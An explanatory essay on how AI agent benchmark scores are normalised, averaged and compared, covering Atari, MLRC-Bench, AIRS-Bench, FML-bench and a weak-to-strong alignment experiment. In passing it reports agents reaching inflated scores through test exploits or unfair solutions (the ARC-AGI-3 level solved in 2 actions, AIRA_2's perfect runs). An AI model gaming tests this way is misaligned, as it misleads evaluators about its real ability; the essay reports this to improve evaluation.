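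In *Boxing*, each additional punch that lands adds more than 8 percentage points to the agent's score. In the paper's runs, the agent TWISTER averaged 97.8 points, which is 814% of the human gap. In *Seaquest*, where the tester scored 42,054.7, the same agent closed 1.3% of the gap (own arithmetic). Some of this contrast comes from the games and some from how good the tester was at each.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the tester's score with the human world record, which was available for 58 games. On the tester-based scale, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, had a median of about 200% on that scale and was widely regarded as better than human. With world records as the upper reference, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

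The records are also an imperfect reference because people set them over several hours of play, while most papers stopped the agents after 30 minutes. In games where an agent never loses, the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and compared its results with and without the time limit. Removing the limit raised the mean from 17.1% to 24.5% of the gap to the record, but the median only from 2.6% to 2.8%. This suggests that the time limit explains a good part of the shortfall in a few games but little of it in a typical game.

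Agents have since improved greatly on both scales. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that LBC, a later agent, averages 11,236% against the tester and 76.67% against the world records, so the label "superhuman" fits only the first average. One average can't be converted into the other, because every game has its own t.

### From 97% to 422%

A recent alignment experiment allows the same conversion with a single division. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 for a group of AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 on the same problem. The result can go on three scales (the last two scores are own arithmetic):

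| Scores 0 | Scores 100% | Agents' score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | Strong model trained on correct labels | 97% |
| Weak teacher | The two researchers' result | 422% |
| The two researchers' result | Strong model trained on correct labels | 96% |

The first scale measures how close the agents came to recovering the performance lost by using a weak teacher. The second compares the agents with people, and the third measures how much the agents closed the gap that the people had left.

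The 422% figure is the most striking and the least stable, because it depends on a PGR of 0.23 from two people who spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier research. The agents worked for five days, but several ran at once, for a total of 800 hours. Assuming eight-hour days, the two researchers worked 112 hours in total. If a longer effort or a larger group of people had reached 0.50, the agents' score would be 194% on the second scale and still 97% on the first.

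### Choosing an upper reference

The references differ in what it means to reach them:

| Upper reference | Example | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | MLRC-Bench | Level with the best of everyone who entered |
| Median of those who succeeded | ARC-AGI-3 | Level with a typical person who can do the task |
| One or two recruited people | AppSci-Bench | Level with particular people under similar conditions |
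| Best published result | AIRS-Bench, NatureBench | Level with the literature on a given date |
| Model trained on correct labels | PGR | Nothing lost by using a weak teacher |
| Perfect score | Headroom closed | Nothing left to gain on the test |

Recruited people are the most relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to give a task to an agent instead of an employee, provided enough people are recruited. A competition winner or the best published result is suited to judging whether agents could advance a field. Like a winning competition score, the best published result is the highest among those who attempted the problem, but nobody knows how many people tried and published nothing.

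A perfect score doesn't change when a better human team competes, but it may be unattainable. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, for example, a flawless method would score only about 95%.

### What a score above 100% can mean

How far above 100% an agent can get depends on how much room the human reference left. If x is the best possible raw score, the highest possible value is

$$g_{\max} = \frac{x-b}{h-b}$$

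The highest possible score is 833% in *Boxing* and 101% on the invoice task in AppSci-Bench, where both people scored 0.99. An agent that did the invoice task perfectly would look barely better than human, while one that scored 24 points in *Boxing* would be at about 200%. The amount by which a score exceeds 100% therefore can't be compared between tasks.

An agent may score above 100% because it found a better method than any of the people it was compared with. It may also do so because those people were few or short of time, as with the two researchers, because its best attempt was lucky, or because it found a flaw in the test. Repeating the method on new test data would reveal whether the agent was lucky. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level that people finish in 20 actions and an agent finishes in 2 through an exploit. Without a cap on the score for each level, that level would dominate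 the game's average.

ARC Prize therefore caps the credit for each level. Under the original cap of 100%, a player who beat the reference easily on every level but one still finished below 100%, because the good levels couldn't make up for the bad one. The foundation raised the cap to 115% in April 2026, but the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%, so an agent that solved every game in half as many actions as the human reference would get the same total as one that only matched it. MLRC-Bench has no such cap, so a result above the top human would show in full, and somebody would have to read the agent's code to find out what produced it.

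## Task difficulty and the shape of the scoring scale

An agent that closes 10% of the gap on each of two tasks hasn't necessarily made equal progress on both, even if the baselines and human references are equally good. One task may be harder than the other, and "harder" can mean three things:

- The gap between the baseline and the top human score is larger.
- People need more work to cross the gap.
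- Agents make headway less often.

The fraction of the gap closed corrects only for the size of the gap. The formula divides by h − b, the top human's lead over the baseline, so if that lead doubles, the same gain in raw score counts half as much. The formula ignores how long the winner worked and how many agents got stuck. Zhang and colleagues cite differences in intrinsic difficulty as a reason for using the measure, but the formula can't fully correct for those differences.

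### Rainfall and video

In MLRC-Bench, the size of the gap is a poor predictor of how well agents do. The table's seven configurations are five models with the standard scaffold and GPT-4o with two kinds of added ideas.

| Task | Top human's gain over the baseline | Gap closed, lowest to highest | Configurations past 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | 61.9% | −94.7% to 11.8% | 4 of 7 |
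| LLM merging | 68.2% | −1.0% to 5.0% | 0 |
| Rainfall prediction | 212.0% | 12.3% to 47.5% | 7 of 7 |
| Temporal action localisation | 284.6% | −0.5% to 0.8% | 0 |
| Meta-learning | 304.5% | −4.9% to −1.1% | 0 |
| Product recommendation | 412.6% | 0.0% to 3.0% | 0 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 621.3% | 4.0% to 39.9% | 6 of 7 |

The rank correlation between the human's gain and the agents' best result is −0.18 (own arithmetic), which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven tasks. The human's gain was about a third larger on temporal action localisation, where agents have to mark actions in short videos, than on rainfall prediction. Yet every configuration closed at least 12% of the gap on rainfall prediction, and none closed as much as 1% on action localisation.

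Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o probably reached 47.5% on rainfall because similar solutions, such as variants of U-Net, are readily available online. U-Net, a 2015 neural network for medical images, takes an image and produces another. The rainfall task is similar in form, taking four satellite images and producing 32 rain maps. The competition had also run in 2022, and a report on that round is in the conference proceedings. A language model's training data could easily have included suitable methods.

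The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. The agents also had twice the steps and twice the time on rainfall as on the other tasks, which may have helped. On backdoor trigger recovery, the other task with high scores, the weak baseline is the more likely reason.

Counting an agent's mistakes is another way to measure difficulty, and it can disagree with the scores. Gemini-exp-1206 passed wrong arguments and referred to nonexistent files more often on rainfall than on other tasks, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that some tasks challenge the model more. But elsewhere they call rainfall relatively easy because every agent made a meaningful gain there. On meta-learning, the same model made few errors but never beat the baseline, which shows that an agent can write working code without having an idea that improves the result.

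The table has no column for human effort because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many hours the winning teams worked. A competent person using a well-known network might close a good part of the gap on rainfall in a day or two, while action localisation might take weeks before anything improves. If so, closing 10% of the gap on action localisation would be the larger achievement, but the published data aren't enough to confirm this.

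### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly every agent gets about the same low score. Four of the seven MLRC-Bench tasks show this effect. The scores of the seven agent configurations lie within 1.3 points of each other on action localisation, 3.0 on product recommendation, 3.8 on meta-learning and 6.0 on LLM merging. Differences this small could easily come from chance, since each score is the best of only eight attempts. The benchmark therefore separates agents mainly on the other three tasks.

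A floor also hides progress. If one agent has no workable approach to action localisation and another has a good approach with a bug that spoils the result, both would score about 0, although the second may need only a small correction.

AIRS-Bench, the set of 20 tasks from recent papers, shows the same pattern. Lupidi and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups of five by the agents' average scores. In the easiest group, agents that searched through many solutions averaged 0.67, while those allowed a single attempt averaged 0.11. In the hardest group, the two averages were 0.03 and 0.01. The grouping is based on the agents' own scores, so it is weak evidence of why a task is hard. Failed submissions count as 0, so a task could be in the hardest group because agents had trouble producing a valid file.

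### Ceiling effects

At the other end of the scale, a ceiling effect occurs when most agents get nearly the same high score. MLRC-Bench's published results had no ceiling effect, as the highest score was 47.5%. A possible case is *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 31 planning problems from paid consulting projects. The benchmark first checks whether an agent's plan meets all of the client's requirements. If it does, the benchmark divides the plan's quality by that of the plan an expert delivered to the client.

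Across eleven models from 2026, the share of acceptable plans ranges from 45.2% to 88.4%, but average quality relative to the expert ranges only from 96.9% to 101.0%. If the experts' plans were already close to the best possible, no model could have done much better. But Wang and colleagues warn that each model's quality score covers only the problems it solved acceptably, so a model that failed on the hard problems may look as good as one that solved them. The quality score is also a ratio without a baseline, and such ratios tend to be close to 1 anyway.

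The main score in *OR-License* counts an unacceptable plan as 0 and averages over all the problems. This separates the models much better, with scores from 43.8% to 86.6%. About 86% of the best model's remaining gap to the expert comes from unacceptable plans, and the rest comes from acceptable plans that are worse than the expert's.

Benchmark developers can also set a ceiling themselves. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of training programs, uses the gap formula but limits each task's score to between −1 and 1. This prevents a task with a tiny gap from dominating the average. A run like the one that scored −4,479% on the materials science task in ResearchGym would count as −100%. However, an agent that matches the upper reference gets the same score as one that far exceeds it.

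### The competitions that Zhang and colleagues left out

Zhang and colleagues had good reason to exclude competitions that newer models had largely solved, since a task on which every agent scores 100% can't show which agent is better. But the exclusion means that the 9.3% average partly reflects the choice of tasks. If they had kept three hypothetical competitions on which gemini-exp-1206 closed the whole gap, its average over ten tasks would have been 36.5%.

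The plan to retire tasks once scores saturate could keep the average score low even as agents improve every year, because the tasks they had mastered would no longer count toward it. To measure progress, researchers would have to run old and new agents on the same tasks.

Lupidi and colleagues instead reduced about 100 candidate tasks to 20 by searching for a subset on which each agent's average score stayed close to its average on the full collection. The difference was never more than 0.02, so this last cut didn't make the benchmark harder. The full collection may still have been harder than a typical sample of research problems, because the researchers favoured tasks with room for improvement.

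### From 90% to 99% accuracy

Equal steps may not represent equal progress even within a single task. Take an invented task where the baseline has an accuracy of 90%, the agent 95% and the top human 99%. The agent has closed 5 of the 9 points, or 56% of the gap. In terms of errors, the baseline gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, the agent 5 and the human 1. The agent has halved the errors, while the human has divided them by ten. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving counts the same, the agent has closed

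$$\frac{\log 10 - \log 5}{\log 10 - \log 1} = \frac{0.301}{1} \approx 30\%$$

AIRS-Bench uses a scale of this kind. Lupidi and colleagues transform every raw score s before they apply the gap formula:

$$\phi(s) = -\log_{10}\left|s - s_{\text{opt}}\right|$$

where s_opt is the best score that is possible in principle, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for an error measure. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 then counts as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999. They call this the "march of 9s", after a phrase popularised by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for the growing effort that each further step in reliability takes. They also computed scores without the transform, and consider that version simple and easy to interpret but potentially misleading when the gap to a perfect score is very small.

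The logarithmic transform lowers scores between the two references and raises those above the upper one. The same AIRS-Bench runs average 0.21 on the logarithmic scale and 0.33 on the linear one (own arithmetic from the group averages). *AIRA_2* reports a run with 91.3% accuracy on the pronoun test WinoGrande, above the best published result of 85.4%. The run scored 130% on the logarithmic scale and would have scored about 109% on a linear one (own arithmetic).

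The choice of scale also affects comparisons between agents. Over all 20 tasks, scaffolds that search through many solutions average 0.33 on the logarithmic scale, against 0.24 for those that revise one solution step by step. On the linear scale the averages are 0.47 and 0.43, so the lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04 (own arithmetic). Lupidi and colleagues tested the two kinds of scaffold with different sets of models, so neither lead isolates the effect of the scaffold, but both leads come from the same runs.

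MLS-Bench uses a third shape. When a metric has a maximum, Lyu and colleagues compute the fraction of the distance from the lower reference to that maximum that a method covers. They then raise this fraction to a power γ, chosen so that the best human method scores 0.5. In the example with 90%, 95% and 99%, γ is about 6.6. The table adds an agent that reaches 99.5%, and doubles the MLS-Bench scores so that the human scores 100% in every row (own arithmetic).

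| Scale | Agent at 95% | Human at 99% | Agent at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 56% | 100% | 106% |
| Logarithmic, as in AIRS-Bench | 30% | 100% | 130% |
| Power curve, as in MLS-Bench | 2% | 100% | 143% |

The first agent has closed more than half of the gap or almost none of it, depending on the scale. The right scale depends on what the score is for. Someone who has to correct every wrong answer by hand makes 5 fewer corrections per 100 answers with the agent and 9 fewer with the human's method, so the linear scale measures the benefit to them. A logarithmic scale makes more sense if each halving of the error rate takes about the same amount of research. That may be true of some problems, but Lupidi and colleagues don't test it on their 20 tasks.

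### The judgement in a logarithmic scale

A logarithmic scale requires someone to decide what the best possible score is. If wrong test labels lower that score to 99.5% in the example, the agent at 95% has closed 25% of the gap instead of 30%.

The optimum matters even more in forecasting. On an AIRS-Bench task about demand for shared rides, the best published error is 1.185, and an agent reached 1.153. With 0 as the optimum, the agent removed 2.7% of the remaining error. But nobody can predict ride demand perfectly. If the lowest achievable error were 1.1 (an invented figure), the agent would have removed 38% of the removable error.

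The scale also gives a perfect score an infinite value, because the logarithm of a zero distance is infinite. This happened on another pronoun test, where the best published accuracy was 96.2% and *AIRA_2* reports a run with every answer right. The results table lists both the best and the average score as infinite. On a linear scale, that run would have scored about 106% (own arithmetic). *AIRA_2* attributes such perfect results mostly to unfair solutions, so the average can be affected most by the least trustworthy runs.

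Checking a scale against a ranking can't show which shape is right, because a linear scale and a logarithmic one always give the same order on a single problem. *InnoGym* (2025) used a logarithmic function to convert the rank-based leaderboards of three optimisation contests into absolute scores. For the 2018 contest, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original order. The conversion therefore kept the teams in nearly the same order, but this is no evidence that the distances between them are right.

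### Converting scores into human hours

One way to avoid choosing a curve is to measure human effort directly. Suppose researchers give people the same task and record their typical score H(t) after t hours of work. They can then convert an agent's raw score a into the time at which people first reach it:

$$T(a) = \min\{t : H(t) \ge a\}$$

Like a rank, T(a) stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the metric, because the agent's score and the human curve are transformed together. The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale therefore doesn't affect T(a), and neither does the top human score.

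Converting scores to hours of human work could change which result looks better. In a hypothetical example, people close 45% of the gap on the rainfall task after 6 hours by adapting a known network, but need 30 hours to close the first 5% on action localisation. An agent that scores 5% on action localisation has then done the equivalent of five times as much human work as one that scores 45% on rainfall.

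Nobody seems to have published such curves for the MLRC-Bench competitions. Leaderboard histories are a poor substitute because they record calendar dates instead of hours worked, and the top score on a given day is the best from the whole field rather than a typical person's score. The unlearning competition received fewer than two submissions per team, so most teams left no record of gradual improvement. RE-Bench comes closer to what the method needs. Lupidi and colleagues count 71 human attempts across its seven tasks, or about ten per task.

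For each task, researchers would need several suitably skilled people who start from the agent's baseline, with the same hardware and access to AI tools. They would have to save each person's work at regular intervals, score it on the hidden test data, and log the hours actually worked. They would also have to keep the results of people who gave up, since a curve based only on those who succeeded would make the task look quicker than it is. With ten people per task working 40 hours each, seven tasks would take 2,800 hours, or 350 eight-hour working days.

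A project's price is an easier way to estimate effort. The projects behind *OR-License* were worth $3.68 million in total. A price covers the whole project, though, so it may indicate what the expert's result cost but not what a result half as good would have cost.

*AI Research Preference Models* applies the same idea with an agent in place of people. An agent that picks its next experiment at random from several candidates averaged 0.684 on AIRS-Bench after 24 hours. When a language model chose the more promising candidates, the agent reached that score in about 15 hours and finished at 0.711, or at 0.729 if the language model could run small trials first. A saving of nine hours is easier to interpret than a gain of 0.045, but it depends on the score used to measure it. The version with trials improved slowly at first, so it might have shown no saving at a lower score.

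Human hours would have the same limitation, and they would be least precise where people's progress levels off. If the typical person goes from closing 70% of the gap to 72% between the 50th and the 100th hour, a lucky two-point gain in that range would add 50 hours to an agent's result. Scores above the best human score or below the baseline have no equivalent in human hours. On the four MLRC-Bench tasks with floor effects, 12 of the 28 published results are below the baseline and none closes more than 5.0% of the gap (own count), so the conversion would be of little use there until agents improve.

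## Averaging over tasks and repeated runs

A benchmark's headline figure is usually the mean of an agent's scores over all tasks, and each score may come from several runs. In MLRC-Bench, which model ranks first depends on how the scores are combined.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first and last

Zhang and colleagues report the same runs on two scales. The highest mean gap closed is gemini-exp-1206's 9.3%, and the lowest is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −5.2%. The highest mean percentage improvement over the baseline is Claude's 31.9%, followed by gemini-exp-1206's 25.0%.

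Task by task, the two models are level. Claude did better on action localisation, product recommendation and trigger recovery, gemini-exp-1206 did better on meta-learning, rainfall and unlearning, and they tied on LLM merging. The overall order therefore depends on how much each win counts. This table shows how many points each task adds to Claude's mean relative to gemini-exp-1206's (own arithmetic, rounded):

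| Task | Percentage over the baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger recovery | +23.9 | +3.9 |
| Machine unlearning | −8.9 | −14.3 |
| Rainfall prediction | −8.6 | −4.1 |
| Other four tasks together | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| **Claude's lead** | **+6.9** | **−14.5** |

On unlearning, Claude's raw score was 58.6% below the baseline. The best human improved on the baseline by only 61.9%, so Claude's score is −58.6/61.9, or −94.7% of the gap. On trigger recovery, Claude beat the baseline by 247.9%, but the best human beat it by 621.3%, so Claude closed 39.9% of the gap.

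Write Hᵢ for the top human's percentage gain over the baseline on task i, and gᵢ for the share of the gap that the agent closed there. The agent's own percentage gain is then Hᵢgᵢ, and its mean over n tasks is

$$\text{mean improvement over the baseline} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i\, g_i$$

Averaging percentage improvements is therefore the same as averaging gaps closed, with each task weighted in proportion to the top human's gain. Trigger recovery gets 32% of the total weight and unlearning gets 3% (own arithmetic).

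Those weights favour tasks with weak baselines, which is hard to defend when the baseline for trigger recovery does little better than guessing. But averaging the gap closed gives too much influence to tasks where the human gain was small, such as unlearning. Losing 1% of the baseline's raw score lowers an agent's gap closed by 1.6 points on unlearning and 0.16 points on trigger recovery. Claude's first place therefore depends on one task, and its last place on another.

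### Medians, clipping and missing tasks

The gap-closed results can also be combined in other ways. All rows except the first are own arithmetic, in percent of the gap:

| Rule | gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all seven tasks | 9.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | −5.2 |
| Mean without unlearning | 9.9 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Mean without rainfall | 3.7 | 2.1 | −1.6 | 0.7 | −8.5 |
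| Mean with losses set to 0 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Median | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

Gemini-exp-1206 leads in every row, but its lead over Claude ranges from 0.2 to 14.5 points. Claude is second in four of the six rows and last in the other two. Claude would have had the highest mean if it had closed a little over 6.7% of the gap on unlearning, and GPT-4o closed slightly more than that with human ideas. Gemini-exp-1206's mean depends just as heavily on rainfall, which accounts for two-thirds of its total.

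Setting losses to 0, or clipping them, makes sense if the agent's user can recognise a bad result and go back to the baseline. It makes less sense on unlearning, where Claude's method beat the baseline on the development data and failed only on the test data, so a user who relied on the development result would have adopted it. Clipping less severely, at −100% as AgentHPOBench does, would leave Claude's mean unchanged, because −94.7% is within the limit.

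Clipping at 0 also rewards erratic agents. Suppose an agent's methods are on average exactly as good as the baseline, and its scores vary around 0 in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected score after clipping is

$$E[\max(0, X)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

With a standard deviation of 10 points, the agent appears to close 4% of the gap. Averaging more runs doesn't remove this error if the benchmark clips each run's score before averaging. *FML-bench* does this, so small positive averages there are weak evidence of improvement.

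A median avoids the influence of extreme results, which were already a problem in early Atari research. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, one learning method had a far better average score than its rivals entirely because of the game *Zaxxon*, and using the median removed most of that advantage. But as *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) points out, an agent could score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing its median. In MLRC-Bench, Llama's median of 0.5% is its result on action localisation, and it would be the same if Llama had closed the whole gap on rainfall.

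*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean as a compromise. Researchers pool the scores from all runs and tasks, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. The paper gives the example of two agents with normalized scores above 50 on *James Bond*, where 1 is the human level. In an average over 50 games, a score of 50 on one game would add a full point to the mean. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean because *Breakout*, *Boxing* and *Krull* are easy for learning agents and inflate the ordinary mean.

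But discarding the extremes may discard whole tasks. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that almost all of a game's five runs often landed together in either the top or bottom quarter of scores, so the interquartile mean removed the game rather than an unlucky run. An agent could then improve greatly on its worst games without changing its score. The objection is stronger for MLRC-Bench, which has only seven tasks and publishes one result for each. The interquartile mean for Claude omits both its failure on unlearning and its success on trigger recovery, the two results that most need explaining.

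### The geometric mean

People who want an agent to be competent at everything sometimes prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. Take two invented agents, one that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three tasks and another that closes 50% on each:

| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven agent | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.603 | 0.9 | 0.201 |
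| Even agent | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

If the tasks are separate projects, the uneven agent is more useful because it nearly matches the best human on two of them. If they are stages of one project and a failure at any stage ruins the result, the even agent is better.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If the uneven agent's worst score rises from 0.01 to 0.02, its geometric mean rises by 26%, from 0.201 to 0.253, while its arithmetic mean rises by only 0.003. Most MLRC-Bench results are within a few points of 0, where such a change could easily be chance. The geometric mean also isn't meaningful for negative scores. All seven configurations scored below the baseline on meta-learning, so if negative scores were set to 0, each configuration would have a geometric mean of 0.

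One way around this is to take the geometric mean of the ratio between the agent's raw score and the baseline's, which is positive even for a loss. For the five models, it gives these average improvements over the baseline (own arithmetic):

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-exp-1206 | 25.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.9% | 9.6% |
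| o3-mini | 11.5% | 9.3% |

Claude drops from first to fourth, although both columns use the same percentages. A loss of 58.6% leaves 41.4% of the baseline's score, so offsetting it takes a gain of 142% elsewhere in a geometric mean, but only 58.6% in an arithmetic mean.

This version has an advantage that the gap closed lacks. With aᵢ and a′ᵢ for two agents' raw scores and bᵢ for the baseline's, the baseline cancels when we compare the agents:

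$$\frac{\left(\prod_i a_i/b_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i a'_i/b_i\right)^{1/n}} = \left(\prod_i \frac{a_i}{a'_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Replacing a baseline therefore can't change the agents' order here, although it can when they are ranked by mean gap closed. Replacing the top human score can't change the order either, because the calculation doesn't use it. But adding a constant to a metric still can, and the result doesn't show how close the agents are to human performance.

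### An average of two scales

The Stanford University database that holds the results by Zhang and colleagues ranks the seven configurations by the average of their two means (the last column but one is own arithmetic):

| Configuration | Mean gap closed | Mean over the baseline | Average of the two | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-exp-1206 | 9.3% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 0.171 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.2% | 31.9% | 13.4% | 0.134 |
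| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 20.6% | 13.0% | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 0.123 |
| GPT-4o with Chain-of-Ideas | 7.1% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 0.108 |
| o3-mini | 4.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 0.078 |
| GPT-4o with human ideas | 3.5% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 0.075 |

The combined figure has no clear meaning, because 100% means matching the best human on one scale and doubling the baseline's score on the other. The best humans would score about 1.90 on it.

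The percentages over the baseline are larger and vary more, so they largely determine the database's order. That order matches the ranking by mean percentage over the baseline, except that the top two configurations are swapped. GPT-4o with Chain-of-Ideas has the second-highest mean gap closed but is fifth in the database. Reading the database's figures as shares of the gap closed would nearly double gemini-exp-1206's result.

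### How measurement error grows in a small gap

The rules so far treat each score as exact. In practice, an agent's raw score a varies between runs, and the baseline's score b and the top human's score h also contain some error. To see how these errors affect the gap closed, g, differentiate the formula with respect to each score:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial a} = \frac{1}{h-b}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial b} = -\frac{1-g}{h-b}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial h} = -\frac{g}{h-b}$$

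If the three errors are independent and small compared with the gap, the variance of g is approximately the sum of the squared derivatives times the variances:

$$\text{var}(g) \approx \frac{\text{var}(a) + (1-g)^2\,\text{var}(b) + g^2\,\text{var}(h)}{(h-b)^2}$$

The denominator, the gap between the baseline and the top human score, matters most. Halving the gap doubles the error in g for the same errors in the raw scores. If an agent's accuracy varies by half a point, the error is 2.5% of the gap when the best human leads the baseline by 20 points, and 50% when the lead is one point.

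For an agent near the baseline, the baseline's error counts almost in full and the top human's hardly at all, and the reverse is true for an agent near the top human. Suppose that each of the three scores on the unlearning task has a standard deviation of 0.002 (an invented figure). The gap is 0.0376, so the standard deviation of g is 7.5 points for an agent at 0%, 6.5 points for one at 50% and 12.7 points for one at −94.7%. The threshold for a successful run, 5% of the gap, would be smaller than all three.

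Comparisons between agents are more reliable than the individual scores suggest, because both agents share any error in the references. For two agents with raw scores a₁ and a₂ and gaps closed g₁ and g₂,

$$\text{var}(g_1-g_2) \approx \frac{\text{var}(a_1)+\text{var}(a_2)+(g_1-g_2)^2\left[\text{var}(b)+\text{var}(h)\right]}{(h-b)^2}$$

When the two agents' scores are close, the last term is nearly zero. An inaccurate baseline can then make both agents look better or worse than they are, but it hardly affects the difference between them.

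A single task with a narrow gap can also make an average unreliable. In an invented benchmark, six tasks have a standard error of 2 points each and a seventh has one of 20. The mean of the first six has a standard error of 0.8 points, and adding the seventh raises it to 2.9.

Zhang and colleagues report no standard errors in their result tables, so the uncertainty of the 9.3% is unknown. Eight attempts per task would have been enough to estimate it roughly.

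### What the best of eight attempts adds

If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of eight is μ + 1.42σ. A hypothetical agent that averages 6% of the gap with a standard deviation of 2 points would be reported at about 8.8%. Another hypothetical agent that averages 0%, no better than the baseline, with a standard deviation of 10 points would be reported at 14.2%.

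The reported score also depends on the number of attempts. With only three attempts, the second agent's reported score would be 8.5%. Researchers therefore can't compare a best-of-three score with a best-of-eight score, even when the tasks and formula are the same.

A laboratory that runs an agent eight times to get one good method has to work out which run produced it. Within each attempt, Zhang and colleagues choose the version of the code with the best development result, as any user could, but they seem to choose between attempts by the test result, which a user wouldn't have. Part of the winning attempt's advantage may therefore be luck on the test data, and running the chosen method once more on new data would remove it.

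The best score from eight attempts is also less precise than their mean. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation is 0.61σ for the best score and 0.35σ for the mean.

If Claude's −94.7% on unlearning was the best of eight test results under the rule, every other valid attempt was at least as bad, so the score was probably not due to a single unlucky run. That is a reason to keep it in the average. The evidence would be stronger if the paper stated how many of the eight attempts produced a valid result.

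*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a case in which the choice between the mean and the best run matters. Its system rewrites the code of a research agent, tests each new version and keeps those that score higher. On a weather forecasting task, two improved versions averaged gains of 0.798 and 0.793 over three runs, with almost no variation. The original agent averaged 0.262 and one developed by human engineers averaged 0.404, both with large variation. These two agents each found a comparable solution in at most one run. If either did find one, scoring it by its best run would put it almost level with the improved versions, even though they found such a solution in every run.

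The same system also shows the risk of selecting by a noisy score. It graded up to 100 versions of the agent, and a version that gets a lucky grade becomes the starting point for all later ones. So Srikanth and colleagues don't count the rising grades as evidence that the agents improved in general. They tested selected versions on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection.

### A lead of 0.001 on FML-bench

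One of those four was FML-bench, with its 18 tasks and three runs per task. Srikanth and colleagues give these mean improvements there:

| Agent | Mean improvement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15.0% | 0.9 |
| Best version after 47 rewrites | 19.7% | 1.2 |
| Best version after 85 rewrites | 19.9% | 1.1 |
| Agent developed by human engineers | 19.6% | 1.0 |

The last three are practically indistinguishable. The 85th version leads the human-built agent by 0.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points (my calculation, which treats the errors as independent). Its lead of 4.9 points over the original agent is more than three standard errors and probably real. These standard errors are rough because each is based on only three values. With three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in either direction, so the 19.9% could be anywhere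 from about 15% to 25%.

Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the margins between the leading agents on FML-bench are small compared with this error. The admission is credible because it goes against their interest. They work for Weco AI, which developed the human-built agent, and that agent scored highest in their comparison with the six agents that *FML-bench* originally tested.

The same caution applies to The AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch, which lead the original six with mean improvements of 0.193 and 0.192. Autoresearch is better on nine of the 18 tasks and The AI Scientist v2 on eight, with one tie (own count). On one task about generalising to new kinds of data, The AI Scientist v2 averages 0.245 and Autoresearch 0.067. Without that task, Autoresearch would lead by about 0.01. The AI Scientist v2's three results on that task have a standard deviation of 0.182. This alone gives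 its overall mean a standard error of about 0.006, six times the published lead (own arithmetic).

Repeating the runs reduces this kind of error but doesn't show how the agents would do on other tasks. If the 18 tasks are a sample of the research problems people care about, variation between tasks also adds to the error. The standard error of the difference between the two leaders is then about 0.015 (calculated here from the task averages), so the data give no reason to prefer either agent. *FML-bench* treats them as nearly equal and argues from this that a more complicated search strategy doesn't guarantee better performance. That argument holds whichever agent is ahead, as long as the difference is small.

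### Running GPT-4o again

The Inspect Evals version of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues offers a different check, because another developer repeated the measurement with new code. These are GPT-4o's best results on the six available tasks (the means are own arithmetic):

| Task | Gap closed, original | Gap closed, rerun | Over the baseline, original | Over the baseline, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
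| Temporal action localisation | 0.3% | −0.8% | 0.9% | −2.1% |
| LLM merging | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Product recommendation | 0.6% | −0.9% | 2.6% | −3.9% |
| Meta-learning | −4.9% | −2.9% | −14.9% | −8.9% |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0% | −3.4% | −11.1% | −2.1% |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 10.4% | −0.3% | 64.5% | −1.8% |
| **Mean** | **−1.6%** | **−1.1%** | **7.2%** | **−2.9%** |

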